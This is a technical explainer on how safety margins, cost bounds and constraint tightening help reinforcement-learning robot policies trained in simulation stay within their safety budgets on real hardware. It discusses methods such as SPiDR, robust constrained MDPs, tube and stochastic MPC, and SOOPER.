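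Now imagine a run that takes its first k steps in the simulator and all later steps on the real robot. With k = 0 the whole run is real, and as k grows the run becomes entirely simulated. Raising k by one replaces a single real step with a simulated one. Both versions of that step start from the same state with the same command, and they end a distance Dₖ apart on average. From there both runs continue on the real robot, so their remaining costs differ by at most L·Dₖ, which discounting reduces to γᵏ⁺¹L·Dₖ. Adding up these differences for every k gives

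real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL(D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …)

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). If Δ is the weighted average of the distances, the bound becomes

real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × Δ

Δ is the average model discrepancy over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. If the simulator and the robot are both deterministic, the discrepancy at each step is the size of the model error w. Otherwise it is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which probability has to move to turn the simulator's distribution of next states into the robot's. As and colleagues prove this bound for domain randomization, where the simulated cost and Δ are also averaged over the randomized simulators.

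With γ = 0.99, L = 50 per metre and a real budget of 5, the bound gives these simulated budgets:

| Average discrepancy per step | Correction | Simulated budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 0.495 | 4.505 |
| 0.5 mm | 2.475 | 2.525 |
| 1 mm | 4.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 mm | 9.9 | none left |

An average error of 1 mm per step uses up almost the whole budget, and an error of 2 mm leaves no budget for training. Because this bound uses only the average error, rare large errors matter less than they do for a tube, which has to cover the largest error. But the engineer has to know L, which describes the real robot's future costs. As and colleagues treat both L and the discrepancy as unknown without data from the real system.

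If the cost jumps, there may be no finite L. The braking robot's only cost is 1 for touching the wall, so two almost identical starting positions can differ in expected cost by 1. Random variation in the stopping point smooths the jump. With a standard deviation of 8 mm, V rises by at most about 50 per metre.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, prove a version that does not need L. It measures the discrepancy by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. If the cost per step is at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the correction is

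100 × (ε₀ + 99ε)

where ε₀ is the total variation between the real and simulated starting states and ε is the average total variation per step. With identical starting states, a correction below 5 requires ε below about 0.0005.

However, total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the simulator and the robot are both deterministic and their next states differ by a micrometre at every step, ε is 1 and the correction is 9,900, although the total cost cannot exceed 100. The Wasserstein version suits robots better whenever L is finite. It assumes that the simulator and the robot start in the same state, but the same reasoning covers different starting states. Starting the real robot 1 cm away from its simulated position adds at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the cost.

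The bound also assumes that every error raises the cost. If the real floor grips better than the simulated one, the correction is just as large, even though the robot is safer than the simulation predicts. But an example by As and colleagues shows that no smaller correction would work in general. Here is that example with γ = 0.99 and a discrepancy of 0.01.

A policy chooses once between two actions. Each leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state with neither reward nor cost. The first action reaches the costly state with probability 0.51 in every simulator and 0.52 in reality. For the second action, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.51. The budget is 50.49, exactly the simulated cost of the first action, so domain randomization yields a policy that takes that action for its higher reward. Its real cost is 51.48, which exceeds the budget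 by 0.99.

The two final states are one unit apart and their future costs differ by 100, so L is 100. The only discrepancy is at the first step, so the correction is 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.99, which equals the excess. Training against a budget of 49.5 allows only the second action, whose real cost is 50.49.

### Spreading the margin over the steps

The average discrepancy Δ depends on the policy, but the engineer sets the budget before training produces the policy. A single reduced budget must therefore cover the largest discrepancy any policy might encounter.

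Suppose the simulator is wrong by 0.2 mm per step in gentle driving and by 2 mm per step in hard turns. A policy that always turned hard would need a correction of 9.9, which exceeds a real budget of 5 and so leaves no budget in simulation. A policy that turned hard for a tenth of the discounted time would need a correction of only 1.88.

The engineer can keep the budget at 5 and charge each step for its own discrepancy:

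charged cost = c + γL × discrepancy

The extra cost is then 0.0099 for a gentle step and 0.099 for a hard turn. Over the whole run, the policy that turns hard a tenth of the time accumulates 1.88 in extra cost, which leaves 3.12 of the budget for actual violations. Training can find this policy because the extra cost applies only where the simulator is wrong.

The formula printed by As and colleagues multiplies this per-step charge by a further 1/(1 − γ). Adding up the steps already produces that factor, so the formula applies it twice. For a discrepancy of 1 mm, the formula gives a charge of 4.95 per step and 495 over the run, where the bound requires only 4.95 over the run. The extra factor is safe because it only makes the constraint stricter, and it doesn't affect their experiments, which use a weight chosen by trial.

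### Policies trained on a reduced model

Engineers sometimes deliberately leave part of the robot out of the training model. For example, a drone accelerates sideways by tilting, so a policy can train on a simple model where it sets the tilt angle directly. On the full drone, a low-level controller must turn the body to that angle, which takes time. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, bound how much this delay can reduce safety.

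Let eₜ be the expected difference between the actual and the commanded angle at step t. Rabiei and colleagues assume that

eₜ ≤ αeₜ₋₁ + β × (expected change in the commanded angle)

Here α is the fraction of the old error that remains after each step, and β is the error added per unit of change in the command. If D is the total expected change in the command over the run, the errors of all steps add up to at most (e₀ + βD)/(1 − α). The same geometric sum determines the size of a tube.

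An angle error also changes where the drone goes next. In this result, L stands for the largest change in the probability of any next position and velocity per radian of angle error. The probability of a safe run can fall by at most the sum of these changes. A policy that is safe with probability 1 − δ in the reduced model is therefore safe on the full drone with probability at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

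To compensate, Rabiei and colleagues suggest a stricter constraint in the reduced model. If the full drone must be safe in 95% of runs and the last term is 0.03, the policy should train with δ = 0.02 instead of 0.05. In a CMDP whose cost counts unsafe steps, the budget falls from 0.05 to 0.02 expected unsafe steps per run. Retraining can change how much the policy varies its commands, so the engineer has to check D again.

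The last term is rarely as small as 0.03. In a step of 0.05 s, an angle error of 0.1 rad changes a drone's sideways speed by about 0.05 m/s. If gusts vary that speed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s per step, L is about 2 per radian. With α = β = 0.5 and no initial error, the last term is then 2D. To keep it at 0.03, the commanded angle must change by less than 1° in total over the whole run. If the drone tilts by 10° once and levels out again, D is 0.35 rad, and the guaranteed probability of safety falls to about 30% even if the policy never fails in the reduced model. The formula shows that faster tracking and smoother commands would help, but for many drones it would not give a usable budget.

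Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The goal was at a horizontal position of 9 m, on the edge of the safe set, so any overshoot was a violation. They trained one policy with δ = 0.025, combined it with attitude controllers that differed in speed and damping, and tested each controller from 100 starting states. The drone left the safe set only with controllers that had a natural frequency of at most 5 rad/s and a damping ratio of at most 0.6, which were also the worst at tracking the commanded angle.

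The pattern agrees with the theorem, but the test does not check the theorem's numbers. The simulated drone has no random disturbances, so two different angles always lead to two different next states and no finite L exists. The training algorithm also limited the average cost per step, whereas the theorem limits the total. In a run of 200 steps, an average of 0.025 allows about five unsafe steps. For each of the other controllers, 100 runs without a violation rule out only failure rates above 3% at 95% confidence. Rabiei and colleagues did not test the stricter target by training a second policy with a smaller δ. The theorem covers the difference between the reduced and the full model, but any difference between the full model and a real drone would need a further margin.

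### Charging for disagreement between simulators

The per-step charge requires the discrepancy between simulator and robot, which is unknown before the robot runs. As and colleagues replace it with the extra cost λυ introduced earlier, which they can compute in simulation. Their method, SPiDR, changes only how training collects its data:

1. Draw a batch of simulators with random physical parameters and run the policy in each.
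2. At every step, pass the current state and action to n further randomized simulators and compute υ, the summed variance of the next states they predict.
3. Record the cost of the step as c + λυ, then continue the run in the original simulator.
4. Update the policy with any algorithm for CMDPs, using the original budget d.

Suppose the robot brakes at 3.2 m/s² in half the simulators and at 4.8 m/s² in the other half. From a speed of 2 m/s, they predict speeds of 1.68 m/s and 1.52 m/s after 0.1 s. The variance is 0.0064 for speed and only 0.000016 for position, so υ depends almost entirely on speed. If the engineer used centimetres instead of metres, υ would be 10,000 times larger. The weight λ therefore has to be chosen separately for each robot.

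As and colleagues prove that the real cost stays within the budget d if the penalty added to the simulated cost at every step covers the largest discrepancy between the real robot and any of the randomized simulators. This follows from the cost bound, because the penalties then raise the simulated cost by at least as much as the model errors can raise the real cost. The proof assumes that L and the discrepancy are finite, and that some policy can meet the budget with the penalties included.

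It does not cover λυ, which only estimates the required charge. A second theorem links the two. With a chosen probability, at any given state and action,

largest discrepancy ≤ C₁υ + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The constants C₁ to C₄ depend on the problem, and ε limits how much the real dynamics, and those of each simulator, may differ from the average simulated dynamics. It is finite only if the simulators can produce every next state that the real robot can reach. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but not C₂ε. The constants grow with the number of possible states, so they provide no usable value of λ for a robot whose state varies continuously.

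The theorem also assumes that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount. Without this assumption, the variance υ can be too small, because it is a squared distance. If both the disagreement and the model error fall from 1 cm to 1 mm, the required charge falls tenfold but λυ falls a hundredfold. A weight λ that is just large enough at 1 cm is then ten times too small at 1 mm.

### Trials on a race car and a quadruped

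As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The car had to reach a goal without hitting tyres placed on the floor. It incurred a cost for each collision, which increased with its speed, and for leaving the arena. The Go1 had to follow speed commands and incurred a cost of 1 for each step with any joint outside its soft limits. They trained policies from five random seeds and ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

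Both robots stayed within their cost budgets on hardware when trained with SPiDR, but greatly exceeded them when trained with domain randomization alone. Without SPiDR, the car also often overshot its goal; with it, the car avoided this by driving more slowly. The Go1 result held when PPO, another common learning algorithm, replaced SAC.

The team also tested RAMU, a method by Queeney and Benosman that makes a policy's estimates of future reward and cost more pessimistic. On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. But the team trained RAMU in a single nominal simulator, as in its official implementation, and SPiDR in many. They suspect that the lack of randomization caused most of RAMU's falls and suggest combining RAMU with randomization. The comparison therefore does not show that penalizing disagreement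 works better than RAMU's pessimism.

In six simulated tasks, policies were trained in one set of simulators and tested in another with different physics. SPiDR met the constraint in all six, while domain randomization alone and training in a single nominal simulator each failed in all six. In the three tasks where the number of extra simulators was varied, eight were enough to stay within the budget, and using up to 32 added little training time. The penalty υ also worked for a policy that balanced a pole using camera images, because υ could be computed during training from the simulator's exact state, which the policy never saw.

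Wider randomization did not remove the need for the added cost. In the simulated version of the car task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy trained with domain randomization still violated the constraint. The training simulator left out the forces between tyre and ground, which the test simulator included, and changing the throttle parameter cannot reproduce them. The team accepts that a wider range may improve safety on other problems.

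### A smaller budget on the real car

As and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of lowering the simulated budget. They trained the car without the charge, using budgets of 7.5 and 0. Both reduced the cost on the real car, but not enough to meet the constraint.

The paper gives two explanations. First, common CMDP algorithms struggle when the budget is close to zero. The paper's own algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint with a budget of 0, and the simulated budget of 0.05 in the earlier table could cause the same difficulty. Second, reducing the budget is equivalent to adding the same amount to the cost in every state. A budget strict enough to protect the car where the simulator is poor is therefore equally strict where the simulator is accurate, which can reduce performance.

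The second explanation does not account for the violation at 7.5. That budget may have been too high, since the team did not derive it from the cost bound. They tested nothing between 7.5 and 0, so a budget of 2 or 3 might have worked. The failure at 0 is better evidence about the training algorithm than about the margin, because the policy did not reach its target. SPiDR also had more chances to succeed, with results on the car for four positive values of λ between 45 and 65.

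Another possible reason is that, in the braking robot's case, a policy that passes a tyre with 1 mm to spare has no collision cost in simulation, so lowering the budget does not move its path further from the tyre. Making the simulated tyres larger would have done so, but the team did not compare SPiDR with such a margin.

### Errors that all the simulators share

As the braking example showed, an error that all the simulators share creates no difference between them. If every simulator places an obstacle 5 cm too far from the robot, υ does not reflect that error. The second theorem includes such errors through C₂ε, but the algorithm accounts only for υ.

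The six simulated tasks offer some evidence that the charge can still help. In the quadruped task, for example, training varied motor strength but kept ground friction and body density fixed, so the simulators' predictions could not differ because of friction or density. The policy still met its constraint when the test varied both.

A likely reason is that different errors matter in the same situations. As and colleagues mapped υ for a cart that swings up a pole. υ grew with the force on the cart and, for any nonzero force, peaked when the pole was nearly upright, where small errors grow quickly. A policy that avoids strong forces in unstable positions is less sensitive to many errors, including ones the simulators don't represent. Avoiding those forces does not help with a misplaced obstacle or a sensor offset, which can cause a collision during slow, predictable motion.

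The team also compared the average charge with the actual difference between testing and training costs. The charge was larger in all six tasks, though only slightly in the walking humanoid task. This supports the chosen values of λ for those tasks and policies. The comparison uses averages over whole runs, so it does not show that the charge was high enough in each state.

### Choosing the weight on hardware

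To choose λ, As and colleagues first record the typical size of υ in simulation and pick a range of λ that makes λυ roughly 1. On the real robot, they start with the largest λ in that range and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget.

This last step seems to contradict the aim of being safe without any hardware trials. They reply that if the first λ is large enough, the first deployment is already safe, and later runs only recover performance. That starting value has to come from prior knowledge, such as how accurate the simulator usually is.

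Starting with a large λ and reducing it is reasonable, since a larger λ can only make the constraint stricter. But the engineer can't confirm in simulation that the starting value is large enough, because that depends on the unknown discrepancy between the simulator and the robot. Each reduction also risks violating the constraint, so the robot must be able to survive a violation.

A very large λ can also leave no useful policy. If λυ is about 1 at a typical step and γ is 0.99, the λυ terms add up to about 100 over a run. With a budget of 5, the policy would have to cut its average disagreement to a twentieth of the typical value to stay within budget, even with no violations. Some robots may be able to do this only by standing still.

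### Tests by other groups

Two papers from 2026 tested SPiDR independently, both in simulation. One, by Tangri and Calliess, proposes a method that uses data from a safe older controller to test each new policy before deployment. They deliberately made their training simulators too optimistic. SPiDR stayed safe in all three of their benchmarks, but only with a penalty they tuned for each test environment.

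Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, used a navigation task and a driving task. They tested the policies in 64 new environments whose physics differed from training, with ten random seeds each. The average costs were:

| Training method | Navigation (limit 10) | Driving (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Single nominal simulator | 29.62 | 30.98 |
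| Domain randomization | 35.92 | 21.58 |
| Robust training against disturbed observations | 24.07 | 27.80 |
| SPiDR | 11.20 | 18.53 |
| Han and Feng's method | 8.86 | 16.80 |

SPiDR came much closer to the navigation limit than the other baselines but still exceeded it by 12%. A larger λ might have corrected this, but it would have made the agent even more cautious. Han and Feng report that SPiDR's agent already stopped completely at times to avoid further cost.

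One method uses data from the new environment to estimate which kind of environment the robot is in. The robot acts cautiously while the estimate is poor and less cautiously as data arrive. For the policy without this extra caution, the real cost is at most d + Lε, where ε is the error of the estimate and L is the sensitivity of the cost to that error. The margin can therefore shrink during operation, which a fixed simulated budget does not allow. The guarantee holds only if the real environment lies within the range of the training simulators.

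Han and Feng also report training costs, which we can use to roughly estimate the budget that domain randomization alone would have needed. In the driving task, its cost rose from 15.38 in training to 21.58 in the new environments. If a stricter policy's cost rose by the same 6.2, it would need a simulated cost of at most 13.8 to meet the limit of 20. If its cost grew by the same ratio instead, it would need at most 14.3.

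In the navigation task, the cost rose from 9.63 to 35.92. If a stricter policy's cost also rose by 26.3, no simulated budget would be small enough, because the increase alone exceeds the limit of 10. If its cost rose by the same ratio instead, the simulated budget would need to be 2.7. Han and Feng did not train a stricter policy, so it is unclear which estimate is closer. An engineer who measures a small difference in cost can therefore subtract it from the budget and test again. If the difference is large, it makes more sense to improve the simulator or add a physical margin first.

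### Constraints that hold in every simulator

A robust CMDP builds the margin into the constraint by requiring the policy to stay within the budget under every possible dynamics in a set the engineer chooses. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that meet each constraint under the dynamics that are worst for that constraint.

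Suppose a policy has a cost of 2 in nine of ten equally weighted simulators and 20 in the tenth. Its average cost is 3.8, so it meets a budget of 5 under domain randomization. It fails the same budget in a robust CMDP because its cost in the tenth simulator exceeds 5. If costs are never negative, lowering the average budget to 0.5 also ensures that no simulator's cost exceeds 5. But that budget would exclude a policy with a cost of 2 in all ten, even though that policy satisfies the robust CMDP.

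Robust CMDPs are harder to solve, partly because the dynamics that minimise the reward may differ from those that maximise the cost. Many CMDP algorithms turn the constraint into a weighted penalty and adjust the weight during training. The 2025 method is designed to work without strong duality, the property that this conversion leaves the best achievable reward unchanged. As and colleagues point out that robust methods usually require major changes to an existing training pipeline, whereas SPiDR changes only the recorded costs.

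Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, address the related problem of safely transferring an agent from a controlled training environment when the dynamics that affect safety change. Earlier work had made the transfer safe as long as those dynamics stayed the same. Zubia and colleagues first make the agent robust in the controlled environment, then prove that the transfer is safe under a mild assumption.

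A robust constraint protects only against the variations in its uncertainty set. In Han and Feng's comparison, the robust policy was trained against disturbed observations, and its cost in the navigation task rose to 24.07 when the physics changed instead.

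## How much task performance does a margin cost?

A stricter limit leaves training or planning with fewer options, so the best reward in simulation can only stay the same or fall. On hardware, a margin sometimes improves performance. In experiments by As and colleagues, a race car did better with the penalty for disagreement than with domain randomization alone because it overshot its goal less. Usually, though, a margin reduces speed, reach or task success, and the engineer would like to know by how much before choosing it.

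### The price of a slightly smaller budget

Let J*(d) be the highest expected reward that any policy can earn with an expected cost of at most the budget d. If lowering d from 10 to 9.9 lowers J*(d) from 100 to 99.5, then tightening the budget near d = 10 loses reward at a rate of 5 units per unit of cost.

In optimisation, this price is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, written μ here. Many CMDP algorithms estimate it during training. They look for the policy that maximises

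J(π) − μ(C(π) − d)

and raise μ while the policy exceeds its budget and lower it while the policy has budget to spare. When training settles, one more unit of cost would earn the policy about μ units of reward, so the final μ is an estimate of the price. If the best policy doesn't need the whole budget, μ falls to zero and a small tightening costs nothing.

As the budget shrinks, each further unit of tightening loses at least as much reward as the one before. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* by combining policies. Suppose the best policy for a budget of 10 earns an average reward of 100, and the best policy for a budget of 2 earns 20. A robot that tosses a coin before each run to choose between them earns 60 on average and stays within an average budget of 6. The best policy for a budget of 6 must therefore earn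 at least 60, so tightening from 10 to 6 loses at most 40, and tightening from 6 to 2 loses at least 40.

Paternain and colleagues show that a single policy, which may choose its actions partly at random, can have the same average reward and cost as tossing a coin before each run. Their result covers all possible policies. A neural network can only approximate these, so the result holds for a trained policy up to an approximation error.

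The reward lost per unit of tightening, μ, can't fall as the budget tightens, so tightening the budget by κ loses at least μκ, even for larger margins. If μ is 5 at a budget of 10, tightening the budget by 4 loses at least 20 units of reward.

### An upper bound from the safest policy

The same mixing argument gives a maximum loss. Let the safest policy have an expected cost of d − ζ, so that it stays ζ below the budget. Now follow the safest policy in a fraction κ/ζ of runs and the best policy in the rest. If the best policy uses the whole budget, the average cost is

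(1 − κ/ζ)d + (κ/ζ)(d − ζ) = d − κ

This mixture meets the tightened budget, so the best policy for that budget has at least as high a reward as the mixture. Tightening by κ therefore lowers the reward by at most a fraction κ/ζ of the difference in reward between the best and the safest policy.

With a budget of 10 and a safest policy whose cost is 2, ζ is 8. Tightening the budget by 4 loses at most 4/8, or half, of the difference in return between the best policy and the safest one. If their returns are 100 and 20, the tightened policy's return is at least 60. At the original budget, return falls by 5 per unit of tightening, so tightening by 4 loses at least 20 and the return is at most 80. The engineer therefore knows before training with the smaller budget that the return will be between 60 and 80.

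To use the upper bound, the engineer must train one extra policy that minimises cost and ignores reward. Any policy with a known cost below the tightened budget can be used instead, although the bound may be looser. If the tightening exceeds ζ, no policy meets the budget. The bound also applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. The algorithm used by As and colleagues failed in this way when they set the race car's simulated budget to 0.

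Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, use the bound for a margin against learning error, which remains because their algorithm learns from a finite number of samples. They tighten the constraint by κ so that this error causes no violation. To come within ε of the best reward, the algorithm needs a number of samples roughly proportional to 1/ε². The earlier method they compare it with, which also avoids violations, needs roughly 1/ε⁵. A tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore takes about 100 times as many samples instead of 100,000 times. Like Mestres and colleagues' margin for estimation error, this margin does not cover errors in the simulator's physics.

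*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy* (2022) gives the same proof for discounted totals. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy's discounted total reward can exceed 100. An engineer who knows the safest policy's cost but not its reward can therefore show that the loss in the example is at most 50 units.

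### Why physical margins can be free and then suddenly expensive

A margin on distance sometimes behaves like a margin on the budget. Consider a robot that detects obstacles 0.5 m ahead and brakes at 2 m/s². If it reacts instantly, its highest safe speed is √(2 × 2 × 0.5), or 1.41 m/s. A margin of 0.1 m leaves 0.4 m for braking and lowers the speed to 1.26 m/s. Each further 0.1 m costs more than the last:

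| Margin | Highest safe speed | Speed lost to the last 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.41 m/s | – |
| 0.1 m | 1.26 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 1.10 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.89 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.63 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m/s | 0.63 m/s |

For a small increase in the margin, the robot loses speed at a rate equal to its deceleration divided by its current speed. Without a margin this rate is 1.41 m/s per metre, which predicts a loss of 0.14 m/s for the first 0.1 m, close to the actual loss of 0.15 m/s. For a margin of 0.4 m, the same rate predicts a loss of 0.57 m/s, but the robot loses 0.78 m/s.

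In a narrow passage, a margin may not slow the robot at all until it is large enough to close the passage. A robot 0.3 m wide in a passage 0.5 m wide has 0.1 m free on each side. With a margin of 0.09 m per side, it can still drive down the middle, and the trip takes no longer if the robot keeps the same speed. Once the margin reaches 0.1 m, the robot and its margins fill the passage and the planner has no path through it. If the passage is 10 m long and the only detour is 40 m, the trip at 1 m/s takes 40 s instead of 10 s. Increasing the margin further doesn't affect the trip time until it closes the detour too.

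As the margin in this example widens, the performance lost to each further increase is zero, jumps, and returns to zero, which could not happen with a budget. A smaller budget can reduce the robot's use of the passage gradually, because a robot that uses it in half of its runs has half the expected cost of one that always uses it. But the robot still comes within 0.1 m of the walls in each of those runs, and a margin on distance forbids that every time. The multiplier is still zero at 9 cm, so it cannot be used to predict the jump. For physical margins, the engineer should therefore compare the margin directly with the narrowest gap or shortest stopping distance the task requires.

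### Three controllers on a balancing robot

A balancing robot pays for a margin if the margin makes it give up on falls from which it could have recovered. Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, looked for this loss on a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, a small robot that has to keep moving its wheels to stay upright. They compared three controllers:

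- a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies the measured state by fixed gains,
- ordinary MPC with a linear model,
- MPC with constraint tightening, whose growing tube covers a disturbance of up to 0.075 V on the motor command.

The motors accept at most 2.2 V in either direction. The team simulated 5,000 starting states with speeds up to 1 m/s, tilts up to 1.5 rad and tilt rates up to 1.5 rad/s. They counted a start as stabilised if the robot reached a small region around the upright position where they had proved it would settle. All three controllers stabilised 58.48% of the starts.

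The margin therefore had no measurable effect on recovery, partly because of the controller's design. Its tube grows from zero width, so the next command can still use the full 2.2 V. The limits on speed (0.5 m/s) and tilt (0.75 rad) are also soft, so either MPC may exceed them and incur a penalty. Many of the starts were already outside these limits, and if the limits had been hard, neither MPC would have had a feasible plan from those starts. Fici and colleagues report no violation counts, so it is unclear whether the margin made the robot any safer.

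The hardware tests covered only the LQR, in two runs with short voltage pulses as disturbances. The robot recovered while following a speed command of 0.5 m/s and fell at 1 m/s, as predicted from the simulated region. The paper gives no computation times.

In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related robot whose controller has to issue a command every 0.01 s. Tube-based MPC was too slow for the robot's Raspberry Pi 3 computer, but they did not build an ordinary MPC for comparison, so the margin may have contributed little to the delay.

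Instead, they trained a small neural network on about 2.3 million of the tube controller's decisions, as Nubert and colleagues did for the KUKA arm. The network ran in real time, and its average position error on hardware was 1.7 cm, compared with 2.8 cm for an LQR. But it moved the robot more abruptly than the LQR did, raising the average speed error from 2.6 to 4.1 cm/s and tilt error from 0.017 to 0.024 rad. These differences come from replacing an LQR with an imitation of tube-based MPC, so they do not isolate the margin's effect on performance.

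### Accepting a small risk while walking

Robust MPC, such as the tube controllers with a hard error bound, reserves room for the worst possible sequence of errors, while stochastic MPC only has to satisfy chance constraints. *Stochastic and Robust MPC for Bipedal Locomotion* (Gazar, Khadiv and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on a simulated Talos humanoid walking through a narrow hallway. The robot had to keep its centre of mass within 4 cm of the midline to avoid hitting the walls.

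At each 0.1 s planning step, random disturbances moved the centre of mass by up to 1.6 mm and changed its velocity by up to 16 mm/s. The standard deviations were half of these limits. The team simulated 200 walks for each setting and measured performance as the sum of squared deviations from the desired position, velocity and centre of pressure (the point under the foot where the ground's supporting force acts).

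Ordinary MPC broke the 4 cm limit most often. Stochastic MPC with an allowed violation probability of 5% broke it in at most 5 of the 200 walks at any one moment, within the 10 that this probability permits. With an allowed probability of 1% or less, stochastic MPC had no violations, like robust MPC, and a lower average cost. Zero violations in 200 walks rule out only rates above 1.5% at 95% confidence, so the result is consistent with the 1% target but can't establish that stochastic MPC was as safe as robust MPC.

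Part of the improvement may also come from removing the margin at the foot. To stay balanced, the robot must keep its centre of pressure no more than 5 cm to either side of the middle of the foot. Robust MPC reserved 2.25 cm (45%) of this on each side for feedback corrections. The stochastic controller had no margin here because the team set the allowed violation probability for this limit to 50%. Gazar and colleagues do not report how much of the improvement came from this and how much from the smaller margin at the walls. All the margins were fixed in advance, so neither controller needed more computation during the walk than ordinary MPC.

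Stochastic MPC can use smaller margins because independent errors partly cancel, and how much it saves depends on the feedback. Let the error of the earlier robot that moves towards a wall have a standard deviation of 1 cm per step and a hard bound of 2 cm, the same ratio as in Gazar and colleagues' simulation:

| Feedback gain K | Long-run margin for a hard bound | Long-run margin for a 1% violation probability per step |
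|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 cm | 2.7 cm |
| −0.1 | 20 cm | 5.3 cm |

Accepting the risk reduces the margin by a third when K = −0.5 and by nearly three quarters when K = −0.1. The reduction is larger at K = −0.1 because weaker feedback lets more past errors accumulate, so more of them can cancel. The smaller margins are unsafe for errors that don't cancel, such as those from a wrong friction coefficient.

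### Better models and stronger feedback

In a linear tube, halving the error bound halves the margin. The resulting gain depends on how strongly the margin limits performance at that point. In the braking example, reducing the margin from 0.1 m to 0.05 m raises the safe speed from 1.26 to 1.34 m/s, which recovers about half of the speed lost to the margin. In the passage example, the same reduction removes the 40 m detour. It therefore makes sense to improve the model first where a margin rules out a route or a way of doing the task.

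Wullt and colleagues' simulated Franka arm, running with a safety margin, moved at only about a quarter of the speed it reached with a perfect model and no margin. A better model could save a lot of time, but even careful measurement would recover only part of the lost speed, because sensor noise and random variation would remain.

Stronger feedback narrows the tube but can require a larger margin on the command. The multipliers help to balance the two. In the wall example with measurements that can be off by 1 cm, K = −0.5 needs margins of 5 cm on position and 3 cm on each move, while K = −1 needs 3 cm and 4 cm. If tightening the position limit costs 3 units of reward per centimetre and tightening the command limit costs 2, the estimated losses are

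- 5 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 21 units for K = −0.5,
- 3 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 17 units for K = −1.

The stronger feedback loses less performance. For a robot with plenty of space but weak motors, each unit of margin might reduce performance by 1 unit for position and 5 for the command. The weaker feedback then loses 20 units and the stronger feedback loses 23. These are local estimates, so the engineer should check them by planning with the actual margins. Detailleur and colleagues automate a similar choice by using an optimiser to search for the gain that tightens the limits least.

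### Relaxing the margin as real data arrive

Before the robot has run, the margin must cover everything the engineer doesn't know about the hardware. Each run provides data about the real physics, so a margin that stays the same becomes larger than necessary. Han and Feng's method uses this data to estimate which environment the robot is in. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) goes further with SOOPER, an algorithm that keeps training the policy on the real robot and reduces its caution as it learns.

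SOOPER starts with a cautious policy from simulation or recorded data, called the prior policy. It also trains several neural networks to predict the robot's next state, and their disagreement σ indicates how uncertain the predictions are. To estimate the future cost of the prior policy, SOOPER charges each predicted step

c + λσ

This resembles SPiDR's charge, except that σ is a standard deviation and not a variance, which avoids the scaling problem of a squared distance.

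On the real robot, a new policy proposes each action. SOOPER adds the cost of the run so far to the cautious estimate of the further cost if the robot takes this action and then returns to the prior policy. If the total is below the budget d, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over.

Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 5 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 2. The proposed action, followed by the prior policy, has an estimated future cost of 2, and SOOPER adds 1.5 for uncertainty. The total of 5.5 exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. After more runs, the networks' predictions differ less, so the amount added for uncertainty falls to 0.6. The total is now 4.6, and the robot may take the same action. The budget is still 5, but SOOPER reserves less of it for errors in its own predictions.

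Between real runs, SOOPER trains the new policy on the learned model. A simulated run ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the new policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would get from that point on. The new policy therefore learns to avoid the takeover if it can safely get more reward by itself.

The robot also receives a bonus for visiting situations in which the networks disagree. Without it, the robot might collect data only where it is already allowed to go, and never learn that a faster route is safe. Some of the early runs earn less reward than they could, so that the margin can be smaller later.

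Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER meets the budget in every round of learning. They also bound the total reward it loses during learning compared with the best safe policy. This bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round approaches zero.

The proofs assume that the learned model's uncertainty range contains the real dynamics and that the prior policy is already safe on the real robot. They also assume that, from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. This last assumption is demanding because the new policy may bring the robot into situations that the prior policy would never have entered and had little training for.

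The team tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Across five random seeds, the final policy earned about twice the prior policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning. In simulation, SOOPER also met its constraint on all five tasks with mismatched physics. On tasks where other methods also met the constraint, SOOPER earned about as much reward as they did, or more.

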